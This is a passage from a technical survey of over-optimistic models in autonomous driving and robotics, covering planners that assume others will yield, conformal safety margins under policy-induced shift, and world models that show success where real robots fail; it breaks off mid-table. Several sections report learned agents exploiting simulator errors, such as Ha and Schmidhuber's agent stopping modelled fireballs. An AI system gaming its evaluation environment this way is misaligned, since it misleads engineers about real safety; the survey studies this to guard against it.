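| Decision Transformer, highest return | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer, which searches for high returns | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Plain imitation | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 | 4.6 |
| Separate models, worst case | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 | 1.9 |

The larger tests give weaker evidence that optimism does harm. Aiming for the highest return led to about as many Leaderboard collisions as planning for the worst case, and results varied widely between training runs. In the unfamiliar town, a method that learns cautious estimates of each action's value succeeded in 99% of runs, more than any other method in the table. Tuning the requested return by hand also worked well, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best setting arbitrary and hard to choose without trying it in the test environment.

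### When a planner expects no reaction

A planner can avoid relying on other drivers giving way by predicting their movements first and treating those predictions as fixed. In dense traffic it may then find no safe gap and wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. In the invented merge, such a planner would miss the 53% of occasions when the other driver would have made room.

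In the tests by Mustafa and colleagues, the planner that ignored reactions completed 37.5% of merges into an adjacent lane, compared with 75% for their new planner. It ended in deadlock in 15% of left turns across oncoming traffic, compared with 5% for the new planner. The merge rates are less certain than the others because 37.5% is not a possible result from the 20 runs the paper reports. Ignoring reactions did not make the planner safe either, since it had collisions on the slip road.

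How much a planner gains by predicting reactions depends on the situation. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced their reactive predictions with ones that ignored the robot car's plan. The overall score fell by 4.36 points on 30 lane-change scenarios, mainly because the car made less progress, but rose by 0.14 on a broader set of difficult scenarios. A test made up mostly of ordinary driving may therefore show neither the benefit of predicting reactions nor the danger of overestimating them.

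### Limiting reliance on courtesy

*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes an early planner that predicted what another driver would do if the robot car were absent, then attributed any departure from that prediction to the robot car's actions. Later planners add safeguards against overestimating the robot car's influence.

Distelzweig and colleagues predict how other cars will react to five candidate manoeuvres, then adjust each manoeuvre without repeating the prediction. This saves computing time, but the modelled cars keep reacting to the original manoeuvre even as the plan moves away from it, so the planner penalises straying too far. Without the penalty, the optimiser gained speed by exploiting reactions that no longer matched its plan. Progress rose by 4.0 points on the difficult scenarios, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision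 fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 on lane changes.

The planner by Mustafa and colleagues simulates several possible responses to each candidate plan and adds a heavy penalty if the estimated probability of a collision exceeds a limit. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimate. In the invented merge, a planner that accepts up to a 20% risk of the other driver not yielding would merge if it used the conditional estimate of 12%, but not if it used the interventional estimate of 47%. The three planners that collided more often used the same risk measure but underestimated the risk because their predictions were too optimistic.

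The new planner can also probe by edging towards a gap and checking whether the other driver slows before committing. Like the adaptive aircraft shield of Feng and colleagues, it relies on cooperation only after detecting evidence of it. Probing protects the car only while it can still back out, so the planner has to keep enough room to stop in case the other driver holds speed. The planner had no collisions in 20 slip-road runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

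Before trusting a predicted response, a planner can also check whether its plan resembles anything in the recordings. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest calculating how likely a human driver would be to follow the planned trajectory, and Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for unfamiliar plans. Such checks would catch a bizarre manoeuvre more easily than an ordinary merge at the wrong moment.

Villaflor and colleagues plan for the worst predicted future rather than relying on the most likely response. But that future is only the worst of those the model generates. If the other driver made room in nearly every recorded merge, the model may generate no future in which the other driver refuses to.

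## Statistical guarantees when people react to the controller

Engineers can make a planner allow for its predictor's errors, including wrong forecasts that others will give way, without identifying what causes them. They measure how far people have strayed from their predicted paths and set the planner to keep the car that much further away. Conformal prediction turns this into a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability, but the guarantee can fail if a new controller changes how people behave.

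### From past errors to a safety margin

Suppose a predictor forecasts a pedestrian's path for the next five seconds. Afterwards, engineers score the forecast by the largest distance between her predicted and actual positions, so a higher score means a worse forecast. The scores from walks not used to train the predictor form the calibration set.

Take a calibration set of nine walks with a highest score of 0.7 m. If the next walk comes from the same source, each of the ten walks is equally likely to have the highest score. The new score therefore exceeds 0.7 m with a probability of at most 1 in 10. A circle with a radius of 0.7 m that moves along the forecast path will contain the next pedestrian throughout her walk with a probability of at least 90%. For n scores and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the kth smallest score, where

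k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This argument requires no theory of how people walk, and it works even for a bad predictor, which gets a large radius. It does require the walks to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent walks under the same conditions are exchangeable.

The planner adds the radius to the clearance it must keep. If the car must stay at least 0.8 m from a pedestrian and the radius is 0.5 m, the planner keeps the car at least 1.3 m from her forecast position. As long as she is within 0.5 m of the forecast, the car is at least 0.8 m from her.

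The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. In practice, as Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, they usually have one dataset and reuse it for every later prediction. If the walks in it happen to be unusually predictable, the radius is too small every time. A stricter version therefore also limits the probability δ of drawing such a misleading set. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, replace α with a smaller value,

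ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

and use the score at position n(1 − ᾱ), rounded up. With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ᾱ is about 0.061. The radius is then the 939th smallest score, where the simpler rule would use the 901st. With 95% confidence, a region of this size contains at least 90% of future paths.

### How a new plan invalidates the radius

Suppose the engineers calibrate with a slow car that keeps well away from people. Pedestrians walk straight on, so the forecasts are accurate and the radius is small. The small radius lets the planner drive faster and pass closer to people. Some pedestrians then jump back and others hurry across, so the radius no longer contains enough of them.

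This is a policy-induced shift, a change in the environment's behaviour caused by changing the controller. Pedestrians' walks around a slow car are not exchangeable with walks around a fast one, so recording another 10,000 walks around the slow car would not help. Using the old calibration set has much the same effect as using a friendly environment, because the engineers certify the faster car using pedestrians' reactions to the slower one.

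Recalibrating with the fast car does not fix the problem either, because the radius affects the behaviour it is calibrated on. Recalibration gives a larger radius, which makes the planner more cautious, so people react less and the radius is wrong again.

### Paying for the next change in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this circle by adding enough margin before each change of plan to cover the reactions it could cause. Their method works in episodes:

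1. Start with a radius large enough to make the first plan safe with the required probability.
2. Run the plan many times and record how people move.
3. Compute the radius q from these runs, which is valid only for the current plan.
4. Calculate how far the next change of plan could move people, and add that distance to q.
5. Make a new plan with the enlarged radius and return to step 2.

Step 4 relies on a sensitivity constant, β. If the car's commands in the new plan never differ from the old ones by more than d, no pedestrian's position may change by more than βd at any moment. The score is a distance from a fixed forecast, so it can't rise by more than βd either. The new radius must therefore satisfy

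r_new ≥ q + βd

Suppose the 939th smallest score is 0.8 m, the sensitivity is 1.5 m for each m/s, and the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.2 m/s. The new radius is then 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 m. If the planner can find a plan with this radius, Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the plan is safe in at least 90% of runs. The guarantee holds before the car has driven the new plan.

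The planner needs the radius to make the plan, but d is known only once the plan exists. One solution is to try different radii, planning afresh each time, until the smallest one that satisfies the inequality turns up. A cheaper solution uses a second constant, L, which limits how much the plan changes when the radius changes. With κ = βL, the condition becomes

r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

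r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ) when q ≤ r_old

r_new = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ) when q > r_old

A radius that was too large shrinks only part of the way towards the measured value. For example, if the old radius is 8 m, q is 1.31 m and κ is 0.6, the new radius is 3.82 m. A radius that was too small has to grow past the measured value, because the change of plan may provoke further reactions. With the same κ, if the old radius is 1 m and q is 1.2 m, the new radius is 1.5 m.

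The radius settles when planning with it produces behaviour that requires the same radius again. Theorem 3 assumes that such a value exists and shows that each episode multiplies the radius's distance from it by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. While the radius keeps shrinking, the proof gives a smaller factor, 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1. Safety doesn't depend on convergence, so a radius that never settled could still be valid in every episode.

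### A pedestrian and five drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pedestrian who walks in a straight line but veers away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer. The predictor ignores this reaction. Each episode has 1,000 runs. The radius began at the largest permitted value and settled near 0.78 (in the simulation's units), and the region contained at least the required 90% of paths throughout.

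They also tried recalibrating in every episode without adding the allowance for the next change. In the early episodes, almost no paths stayed inside the region. The large first radius probably kept the car so far away that the pedestrian barely reacted. The measured errors were then small, so the planner brought the car closer, and she veered out of the region. Coverage recovered once the radius stabilised. Two methods that calibrated only once ended with a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero. Their plans scored better on the planner's objective, so an engineer who compared only performance would have preferred them.

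These coverage figures measure how often the simulated pedestrian stays in the predicted region, not how often the car hits her. She always retreats from the car, so she can leave the region and still be safe. A pedestrian who hurries across in front of the car would be a harder test.

In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per episode and κ set to 0.6. Theorem 3 does not guarantee convergence here because κ is above the limit of 1/3. The radius still fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one episode and to about 1 m after five. The reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

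No drone collided under any method, including those without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because every drone had been trained to avoid collisions, so a change in the controller altered the other drones' behaviour only slightly. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but it can't show that the allowance prevents crashes.

The planner used the largest of the radii calculated for the five drones, which guarantees at least 90% coverage for each drone separately. The guarantee that all five stay inside their regions at once is much weaker, because their failure rates of up to 10% each could add up to 50%.

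### Waiting for convergence

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they add no allowance for the next change. They model one round as a function that takes the current distribution of behaviour, computes a margin from it and returns the distribution that results when the controller uses that margin. If every round brings any two distributions closer by at least a fixed factor, the process converges to a single distribution that no longer changes. The promised safety probability applies only to the controller at that point.

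The early controllers can be dangerous, because the process starts with no margin for prediction error. In the two-vehicle simulations, a controller without this margin had collisions in 43% of runs, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among people.

The next table compares three calibration methods. A miss is a position outside the predicted region, and a successful run reaches the goal in time without a collision.

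| | Permitted misses | Calibrated once: misses / successful runs | Recalibrated: misses / successful runs | Recalibrated, predictor retrained: misses / successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% / 90.5% | 12.35% / 96.5% | 4.1% / 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% / 88.5% | 11.03% / 87.5% | 7.1% / 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the controller too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so engineers can't assume that ignoring reactions makes a controller more cautious. With three vehicles, recalibrating without retraining slightly exceeded the permitted rate. The process met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer. They take this as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. A process can therefore look settled before it reaches the state the guarantee covers.

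### A safety margin that causes the accident

The same circular dependence can arise without people, when the error is in a learned model of the machine. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) apply their method to control barrier functions. Such a function is positive or zero in safe states, and the controller limits how fast it may fall as the system approaches the edge of the safe region. A margin allows for errors in the learned model, but the size of those errors depends on where the controller takes the system.

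Their first example is a system that is safe as long as its position x stays at or above 0. In the learned model, a positive command increases x. In reality, it decreases x:

model: dx/dt = u

reality: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

The engineers calibrate with a constant command of −0.3. This increases x, so every calibration run is safe. For runs that last 2 units of time and a failure rate of 10%, the calibrated margin is about 1.34. The new controller uses this margin to set a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is meant to push x harder away from the edge. The margin is calculated correctly, but the model is wrong about which direction the command moves x, so the controller sends x below 0 and fails in every run.

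The remedy is again to limit how much the error can grow when the controller changes and to add that amount to the margin. The guarantee then holds in every episode after the first, and the first controller does not have to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, with a target of 90%. The actual model error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% when they recalibrated without adding that amount and 66.8% when they calibrated once. All three controllers avoided every obstacle, even when the error exceeded the margin. Calibrating once also worked well in a test with a pendulum, so the shift is not always large enough to matter.

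### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore computes one score per mission for each class of robot. For example, if all three aerial robots must stay within their margin, the score is the largest of their three errors. This avoids adding up separate failure rates, which was the problem in the five-drone example.

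An exact binomial calculation also makes better use of the data. With 300 missions and α and δ both at 0.1, it selects the 278th smallest score, while the formula for ᾱ selects the 289th. The difference matters more for stricter guarantees. If the guarantee permits only 1 failure in 1,000 runs with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million runs per episode before ᾱ is positive. The exact calculation requires about 3,000, which is still a lot if each run involves real people and the engineers must repeat the runs after every change of plan.

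Cherenson and Panagou simulated ground and aerial robots moving in formation around obstacles, and compared their method with a version without the allowance for changes in behaviour. In that version, coverage fell below 90% after the first update, and fewer robots avoided collisions. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that the allowance can affect actual safety as well as coverage.

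The allowance also slows the process. The sensitivities in this simulation were 9.4 and 10.3, so each update could close at most about a tenth of the gap between a margin and the measured errors. At such high sensitivities, if the errors exceed the margin, no larger margin satisfies the condition, and the algorithm returns to its conservative starting margins.

### What each method promises

Engineers can also try to use observable conditions, such as traffic density, to anticipate changes in people's movement. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model of how people move under different conditions. During operation, the system observes the current density, generates artificial paths for it and calibrates on those paths. An extra margin covers the difference between generated and real behaviour, provided the difference stays within a limit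 the engineers choose.

This suits changes that come from outside, such as the start of rush hour. But if people react to a new controller while the traffic density stays the same, their reaction can't be detected from the observed density, so the extra margin has to cover all of it.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes the weakest assumptions about how behaviour changes. It enlarges the prediction region after a miss and shrinks it after a success, so the long-run miss rate approaches its target. Rahaman and colleagues note that this does not ensure safety at each moment. For example, a car could meet a 10% target over 1,000 predictions even if all 100 misses came in a row at one busy crossing.

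| Method | When the guarantee holds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, 2025 | In every episode | People's paths change by at most a known amount when the plan changes, and the first radius is safe |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, 2026 | In every episode after the first | The model's error grows by at most a known amount when the controller changes |
| Cherenson and Panagou | After every update of the margins | Errors grow by at most a known amount when the margins change, and the starting margins remain safe |
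| Binny and Dixit | Only after convergence | Each round of reactions is smaller than the last |
| Rahaman and colleagues | During each deployment within the chosen limit | An observable factor, plus an extra margin, accounts for the change in behaviour |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | On long-run average | Almost none about how behaviour changes |

A guarantee for each episode separately is still weaker than one for all episodes together. In the experiment with the pedestrian, each calibration set had a 5% chance of being misleading. Over 20 episodes these chances could add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee that all 20 sets were free of this problem. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence in the whole series would have to limit the chance to 0.25% per episode, which requires more runs or a larger radius.

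### The constants are assumptions about people

Engineers need a safe first radius before they have any data from the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that one can typically choose a radius large enough for any plan the car might follow. Physical limits provide such a radius, but it may be too large to be useful. A pedestrian who can run at 5 m/s could move about 25 m in five seconds, and a car that keeps this far from everyone can't drive through a city. Engineers need evidence about how people behave to justify a smaller first radius. However, a mistake in the first radius affects only the first episode, because the later guarantees rest on new data.

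A mistake in the sensitivity constant affects every update. If the true sensitivity in the worked example is 4 rather than 1.5, the radius should be 1.6 m, but the planner uses 1.1 m. Some pedestrians may be up to half a metre outside the region that was supposed to contain them. Setting the constant to zero removes the allowance and brings back the original fault. The next calibration would reveal the larger errors, but only after the car had driven the unsafe plan among people, much as the runtime monitor in the braking example raised its alarm too late.

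Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for a constant that is certain to be large enough if the limits on how people respond at each step are correct. But small reactions compound from step to step. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 190 over a 50-step run, even if the car always stays at least 0.8 away from her. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 would then add 19 to the radius, whereas a radius of 0.78 worked in the experiment.

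They acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative even for moderately long plans and suggest estimating the constants from data. Engineers would try a range of radii, measure how much the plans and paths change between them, and use the largest rate of change. If the data meet certain conditions, this estimate is large enough with a known probability, which lowers the overall confidence. But the range has to include the small radii that the planner may later use, and testing those with real people would expose people to plans that the engineers have not yet shown to be safe.

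The definition of sensitivity also assumes that reactions change gradually. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can change her decision. Her position a few seconds later then differs by several metres, so a modest constant cannot bound the change. In a large crowd, a small change in speed might change only a few people's decisions, so the distribution of paths would change gradually even though individual paths do not. Binny and Dixit allow for this by stating their assumption in terms of distributions. But the radius can still jump if those few people push the miss rate above its limit.

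The constant is easier to justify for robots, because engineers know how they are programmed. For a simulation of six drones carrying a load, Cherenson and Panagou used the drones' control rules and assumed limits on the force errors to calculate upper limits on sensitivity of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two types of drone. They then ran the same missions with different margins and identical random disturbances, and every measured sensitivity was below the calculated limit. Engineers can't repeat an encounter with a real pedestrian this way, because she sees only one of the two plans and may be in a different mood the next time. Comparing her reactions to both plans requires a simulated pedestrian, and the constant is then only as reliable as that simulation.

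## Learned world models that show success where the real robot fails

Engineers can also train a simulator on recordings of robots. One such simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that takes camera images of a scene and a robot's next actions and predicts the images that should follow. Engineers can use it to test a policy (a learned controller) without modelling every object by hand or using a real robot. But if the training recordings mostly show robots succeeding, the model may show success for actions that would fail on a real robot.

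A policy's score in a world model can be too high for two reasons. The model may have an optimism bias, meaning that it shows success too often whichever policy it runs. Or training or selection may have steered one policy towards the model's errors, which is called exploitation. Optimism bias can leave the ranking of policies intact, but exploitation inflates the score of the very policy the engineers want to deploy.

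### A test inside a world model

The test starts from a real image of the scene. The policy chooses a short sequence of actions, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those frames with more actions. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

Testing robot policies in a learned world model is attractive because it can save human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in 4,186 generated runs of 30 seconds each, using about 100 hours on a data-centre chip.

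Errors can grow during a run because each generated frame feeds into the next. Ma and colleagues found that general-purpose video models often began plausibly, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects changed identity. The policy reacts to these frames, so one wrong image can also change every later action.

### Why success becomes the default

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because the people who collect them tend to filter out failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a model trained on such data works roughly like this:

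P(video | scene, action) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) × P_residual(video | scene, action)

The first factor reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second adjusts for the particular action. In an invented example, the robot lifts the cup in 95% of recordings that start with a cup on a table, so the prior odds of success are 19 to 1. If the robot now closes its gripper too weakly and the second factor favours failure by 5 to 1, the combined odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of success. The model therefore shows the cup rising about 79% of the time, although the real cup stays on the table every time.

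Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that the data may give a model no reason to consider the action at all. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each starting situation x, namely π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

This predictor ignores the action it receives, yet it fits the data as well as f does because it gives the same answer on every recorded example. This is why adding recordings of failures may not help. If every failure starts from a different situation, the model can learn which scenes tend to end badly without learning which actions cause the failure. The proof does not show that real networks ignore actions, since they may generalise from similar scenes.

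The result is a friendly environment that nobody designed: the cup rises with the gripper whether or not the fingers are holding it.

### How large the bias is

Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations of world models by altering successful actions so that they should fail. The six alterations included a weak grip, an early release and a tilted wrist. A model's failure preservation score is the percentage of these cases in which it shows the failure. The scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2, and nine of the 12 configurations scored below 50. All but one of the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per configuration, so small differences between scores mean little.

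Further training on successful demonstrations made the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, much better at ordinary tasks but worse at showing failure. The share of tasks it completed when given correct actions rose from 14% to 92%, while its failure preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Using a larger network did not solve the problem, since the larger version improved similarly on ordinary tasks but scored 12.8 on failure preservation both before and after the training.

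Wan 2.1, a general video model, had the highest score for failure preservation, 87.2. In a pilot study, annotators had rated its videos poorly for visual quality and physical plausibility. Yang and colleagues warn that such a model may be unable to produce a recognisable success, so a model can score well on this measure because its videos are poor.

Xu and colleagues ran altered actions in a conventional simulator to find out which ones failed. They then examined a model that gives each action sequence a value, which should be higher when the task will succeed. The average value was 0.603 for successful sequences and 0.601 for failing ones, and 79% of the 484 failures received a value above 0.5.

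These tests use deliberately spoiled actions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, used actions from four actual policies on three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. That gives 24 combinations with ten runs each, and the correct outcomes came from a conventional simulator. For a baseline world model, the relation between the true success rate x and the predicted rate y was roughly

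y = 0.919x + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time therefore appears to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91%. The bias was largest for the worst policies, which are the most important to catch in a safety test.

Li and colleagues' own model, DreamTrue, reduced the mean error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. With ten runs per combination, its success counts were off by a total of 17 runs instead of 31. Its overcounts and undercounts almost cancelled, so its number of successes over all 240 runs was off by one.

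Ma and colleagues compared success rates in world models with those on real robots for four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket. Models entered in a public challenge often overestimated success, while GigaWorld-1 tracked the real rates more closely.

### Judges that are too generous

The method used to score a world model's videos can further overstate success. In one robot test by Xu and colleagues, an automatic measure counted a generated video as successful if its last images were closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. For 15 failing actions, it counted 13 of one model's videos as successes, while a majority of human raters accepted only 8. After the model was repaired, the measure still counted 6 successes, and the raters accepted none.

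General vision-language models have trouble judging physical contact. When Ma and colleagues asked one to rate the interaction between robots and objects, its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with human scores for how well the videos reproduced real runs. They then trained a judge on human scores from 0 to 3. It gave the same score as people on 87.8% of videos and came within one level on 99.2%. A one-level error can still count a wrong prediction as correct, because level 1 means the world model predicted the wrong outcome and level 2 means it predicted the right one.

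Some leniency is deliberate. Jeon and colleagues instruct their judge to score progress from 0 to 5 and to credit what the policy achieved before the world model broke down. If a cup vanishes halfway to the shelf, the policy keeps its points for grasping it. This is fair when comparing policies, but the score doesn't show whether the robot would have put the cup down safely.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tell their judges to record a success once the completed state appears, even if it does not last. On a sample of videos from a conventional simulator, the judges' verdicts matched the simulator's success test in 99.8% of cases. The rule therefore suits the benchmark, but an engineer worried about falling objects would need a stricter one.

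### When the ranking of policies survives

A world model that inflates scores according to the line above still ranks policies correctly, which may be enough if engineers only want to know which policy to develop further. Correlation coefficients measure this kind of agreement but not uniform inflation, so adding 20 points to every policy's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

| Study | Reference | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
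|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | Eight policies, each scored over many tasks | 0.989 |
| Li and colleagues | Conventional simulator | 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy | 0.937 (ranks) |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven world models | Conventional simulator | Five policies on the same task, averaged over 20 tasks | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulator run twice | Conventional simulator | Five policies on the same task, averaged over 20 tasks | 0.94 |

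Random variation does not explain the low correlations in the third row, because Zhang and colleagues got closely matching results when they ran the simulator again. Some of the tests are harder for a world model to do well on than others. A score over many tasks averages out errors that favour one policy on one task and a different policy on another. The 24 combinations mix easy and hard tasks, so a model could achieve a high correlation largely by predicting which tasks are hard. Li and colleagues also fed the world model action sequences that the policies had already produced, so the policies never had to react to a faulty image.

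Zhang and colleagues removed both advantages by comparing policies within a task and letting the policies respond to the generated frames. Three of their five policies were the same policy trained on different amounts of data, which may have made differences harder to see. They had also fine-tuned every world model on expert demonstrations, and the same kind of training made DreamDojo's smaller version worse at preserving failures.

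Even the model with the best correlation, 0.60, was almost useless for finding where policies fail. Across policies, its failure rates at each stage of a task had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true rates. In one block-sorting task, a policy actually failed in 66% of runs while grasping the smallest block and in 16% while placing it. In DreamDojo, these rates were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placement when the problem was the grasp.

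World models also missed conditions in which a working policy starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized an object in small steps until the success rate dropped sharply, and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small.

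That figure probably exaggerates how insensitive the models are. The researchers chose places where the reference simulator has a steep drop, so a model with an equally steep drop a few centimetres away would also appear insensitive. A misplaced drop is still a serious safety problem because it makes a failing condition look safe.

### The agent that stopped the monsters from firing

In a well-known early example of exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent to play a simple video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first trained a world model on games played at random, then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

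In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the modelled monsters from firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it fade away by moving. This worked only because the agent's movements could push the network into states where its predictions were wrong. Similarly, the late-braking car forced the modelled obstacle to move by speeding up.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model's errors harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions of the next state are.

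| Temperature in training | Average score in the world model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores about 210 in the actual game, slightly more than the agents with nearly perfect imagined scores achieved there. At the lowest temperature, the modelled monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. The agent therefore needed no trick to score well in the model, and the gap in that row is mainly optimism bias.

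At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the real game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. Adding more randomness made the model too hard to learn from. The imagined score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting only by testing agents in the real game.

### Robot policies trained in imagination

The same approach now trains robot policies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, start with a policy that has seen one demonstration per task and improve it by trial and error inside a frozen world model. They add a network that estimates, from 0 to 1, how unreliable each stretch of generated video is. With H as this estimate and R as the reward for apparent success, the policy receives

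(1 − αH) × R

The constant α sets the penalty's strength. The next table gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, after 200 training steps with α = 0.3.

| Policy | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Trained without the penalty | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
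| Trained with the penalty | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training in the world model without the penalty, so a policy can still learn useful behaviour from an imperfect model. On the object tasks, however, success without the penalty rose to 54.2% after 120 steps and then fell to 49.6%. The policy may have begun to exploit the model, but a single dip of this size could also be chance. Chen and colleagues don't report the corresponding scores inside the world model, which would show whether success there kept rising.

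The penalty made the policy worse on the goal tasks. Raising α to 1 increased success on those tasks to 66.2%, but the other two groups did better with α at 0.3. Engineers again need results from outside the world model to choose α.

With α at 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still earns 70% of the full reward, while a failure earns nothing. The penalty therefore makes the policy prefer reliable successes to doubtful ones, but training still favours a hallucinated success over a failure. On a real robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a rival method and 27 for the original policy. These differences are too small to show whether the penalty helps outside simulation.

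### Why the best of many policies is overrated

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors without being trained in it. Engineers who test several policies in a simulator and pick the one that scores best will overestimate its performance on the real robot, even if the simulator isn't optimistic on average.

Suppose ten policies all succeed 50% of the time in reality. The simulator gives policy i the score

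S_i = 50 + e_i

where the errors e_i are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) its density. All ten errors are below 5z points with probability Φ(z)^10. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, so its average, in standard deviations, is

∫ z × 10 Φ(z)^9 φ(z) dz ≈ 1.54

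The winner's average score is therefore 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7, or about 58%. Each policy's score is correct on average, but the engineers report the one with the largest upward error. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

| Policies compared | Average score of the winner | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 50% |
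| 1,000 | 66.2% | 50% |

Even in a perfect simulator, sampling can easily produce an error of 5 points. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. Engineers can remove this sampling error by running the winner again with new random seeds. After selecting their 60 pairs for a large drop in success, Zhang and colleagues took this precaution by measuring the drop again in fresh runs.

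Fresh runs don't help if the error lies in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that one policy's loose grip will hold, it will repeat that error in the next thousand runs. Only a test on the real robot, or in a simulator with different errors, can reveal the mistake.

Errors that all policies share don't change which one scores highest, but they add to its score. With 10 points of optimism bias, the best of the ten policies would score about 68%.

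Selection is still worthwhile when the policies differ in quality. If their true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The winner of ten then scores about 61% on average and has a true rate of about 55%. It is still better on average than a policy picked at random, but half of its apparent lead comes from error in the scores.

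Training resembles selecting among a vast number of policies, but it can do more damage than the table suggests. Each update moves the policy towards whatever earned a high score, including behaviour that benefits from the model's mistakes, so training doesn't rely on chance alone to find them.

### Repairs and their side effects

One way to reduce optimism bias is to train the world model on different actions in the same scene. Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration, keep its first part and alter the rest to varying degrees. They run each version in a simulator or on a robot to see whether it fails, then train the world model on both the failed and the successful versions. The next table compares this training with an equal amount of training on the original data. All the altered runs used for the table came from the goal tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen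 success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| LIBERO tasks | Failures rated as successes | AUROC | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
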